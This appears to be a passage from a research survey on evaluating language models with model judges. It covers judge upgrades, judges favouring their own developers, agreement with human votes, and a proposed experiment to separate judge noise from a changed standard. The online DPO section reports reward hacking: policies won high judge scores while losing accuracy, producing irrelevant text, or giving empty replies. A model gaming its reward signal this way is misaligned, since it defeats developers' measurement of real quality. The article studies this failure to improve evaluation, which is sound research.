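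Lushtaku and colleagues advise researchers to rerun every method they compare and never to copy scores from older tables. They favour judge models with public weights, because nobody can withdraw those and others can therefore repeat the test. The judge's verdicts may still be wrong, even when the test is repeatable.

A newer judge isn't necessarily better, either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared successive sizes and releases of model judges on sets of pairs with known preferences. After correction for 18 tests, only two upgrades made a significant difference, and both were from a 1.7-billion-parameter model to a 4-billion-parameter one. GPT-4.1's later release date alone is therefore no reason to trust its judgments over its predecessor's.

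#### Five judges and one set of votes

The re-test of the SimPO models included no human votes, so it can't show which judge was closer to people's preferences. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, compared model judges with human votes for a different set of models. They took 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine chatbots, each with a human vote, and had five model judges compare the same responses in both orders. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

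Human voters had a clear favourite in 23 pairs of chatbots. The table shows how often each judge also found a significant winner and picked the same one. The last column comes from 500 comparisons that each judge repeated twice.

| Judge | Pairs ranked differently from the human ranking, of 36 | Human favourites confirmed, of 23 | Same verdict in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 22 | 94% |
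| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 | 22 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 17 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 15 | 87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 | 7 | 81% |

A judge run again would repeat most of its verdicts, so randomness within each judge explains little of the disagreement. Collecting more verdicts didn't always help. With samples of up to 100 verdicts, Opus failed to settle reliably on the human favourite in 8 of the 23 pairs, and Luna failed in 16. Where Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed with people, they needed only 25 verdicts, often fewer than the number of human votes needed.

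These results favour the view that the standard is unreliable, but a ranking of only nine chatbots can't show whether a judge's mistakes follow a pattern. When Han and Kim simulated judges that made the same number of mistakes at random, the simulated rankings were as far from the human ranking as the real judges' rankings were.

The direction of the mistakes gives better evidence. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite all favoured chatbots from their own developers more than human voters did. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared judges from four families of open models on the same responses, and found that each family favoured its own by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Anand found a median gain of about 7 points in published comparisons, so such a preference could create or hide a typical gain.

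Confirming a result with a judge from another developer doesn't fully solve the problem. Haiku and Luna agreed on a significant winner in only 8 of the 23 pairs, and 7 of those winners matched the human favourite. Adding Haiku removed most of Luna's errors but left 15 comparisons undecided. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, but both were wrong on one of them.

### Two scores for one trained model

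Researchers can also re-test a gain by measuring the same model in a different way. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues trained small models with an online form of DPO, in which a reward model or a model judge labels new pairs of the policy's own responses. They used the same judge that had supplied the labels to measure each policy's win rate against its starting model. They also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks with answer keys, and ran each experiment with three seeds.

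The results below come from training for harmlessness, with pairs chosen at random. The figures after ± are standard deviations between seeds.

| Judge | Policy | Win rate | Change in benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% ± 1.3 | −5.3 points ± 1.5 |
| DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% ± 32.3 | −12.4 ± 14.1 |
| Skywork, a strong reward model | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% ± 3.2 | +1.2 ± 0.1 |
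| Skywork | Gemma-2B | 73.6% ± 2.9 | +0.3 ± 0.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% ± 1.2 | +0.5 ± 0.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% ± 2.2 | +0.3 ± 0.1 |

The policy with the highest win rate in the table became clearly less accurate. Some policies trained with the weak reward model answered questions with unrelated sentences. One was asked what naphthalene does and gave a reply about an election.

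In another run, Gemma-2B was trained with Beaver, a reward model for safety, and gradually stopped answering. Its average response shrank from 206 characters to 4 by step 300. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, while the win rate was above 70%. An empty response can't be harmful, so Beaver's scores may have been correct by its narrow standard. Collecting more of them would only have confirmed the gain.

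Accuracy on standard benchmarks is also an imperfect way to judge harmlessness training, which isn't meant to improve it. A developer might accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for safer answers, but it wouldn't be sensible to accept a model that has stopped replying.

The two scores didn't always diverge, even with the weak reward model. When Oh and colleagues used DeBERTa to train Llama-3.2-3B for helpfulness, its win rate was 96.1% and its accuracy rose by 2.2 points. Accuracy could also collapse with a strong reward model. Gemma-2B, trained with Skywork on general instructions from UltraFeedback, lost an average of 9.6 points of accuracy across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 17.1. Two almost unharmed runs and one that lost about 30 points would produce figures like these. The win rates averaged 53.0% with a standard deviation of only 3.1, so they showed little sign of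 the lost accuracy.

Both explanations apply here. The win rate didn't show the damage because the judge's standard didn't include the lost abilities, which is also what we would expect from over-optimisation. A researcher who trained only one model could also have missed the damage by happening to use a seed that didn't collapse.

The two scores can even favour different training methods. Oh and colleagues tested whether choosing the most informative pairs works better than choosing pairs at random. With GPT-5 mini judging harmlessness, random choice gave the higher win rate for all three policies, but choosing the most informative pairs gave the larger gain in accuracy for all three. For Qwen3-1.7B, random choice gave a win rate of 85.1% and an accuracy gain of 0.5 points, compared with 66.4% and 0.7 points for the most informative pairs. The win rates differ by much more than they vary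 between seeds, so running more seeds probably wouldn't make the metrics agree.

### An experiment to separate noise from a changed standard

When a gain disappears under a new judge, researchers can find out why by changing one thing at a time. They could store the responses of the starting and trained models and have both the old and new judges compare the same pairs, so that the prompts, training and generated text stay constant.

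Suppose the old judge prefers the trained model on 55% of 1,000 pairs, the new judge prefers it on 48%, and the two judges pick different winners on 30% of the pairs. McNemar's test works for two judges as well as for two classifiers, and the 7-point gap has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.30/1{,}000}$, or 1.7 points. The gap is about four standard errors, which is too large to be noise, so the judges must be applying different standards. By the formula for paired classifiers, about 640 pairs would be enough to detect such a gap with 90% power.

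Running each judge several times, in both response orders, would show how much of the 30% comes from the judges' inconsistency. The researcher could then generate new responses from the same two models, and then train new models with other seeds. If the result changes only at one of these later steps, the judges aren't the cause. The original judge for the SimPO models has been retired, so part of this experiment can't be done on them unless somebody kept its verdicts along with the responses.

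Human votes on the same pairs would show which judge agrees more often with people, but one vote per pair isn't enough. In Han and Kim's data, three judges from different developers all disagreed with the human voter on 15.8% of the comparisons in which each picked a winner. If the judges' errors were independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, or those voters may have made unusual choices, and a single vote per pair can't show which.

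Five or more human votes on each disputed pair could help show whether the judges are biased or people's tastes differ. If most people disagree with the judges, the judges are biased by that standard. If people split evenly, the pair probably has no winner that everyone would accept, and a judge's verdict on it reflects a choice between tastes. Neither result would reveal an error that most people share, so some of the prompts should have checkable answers.
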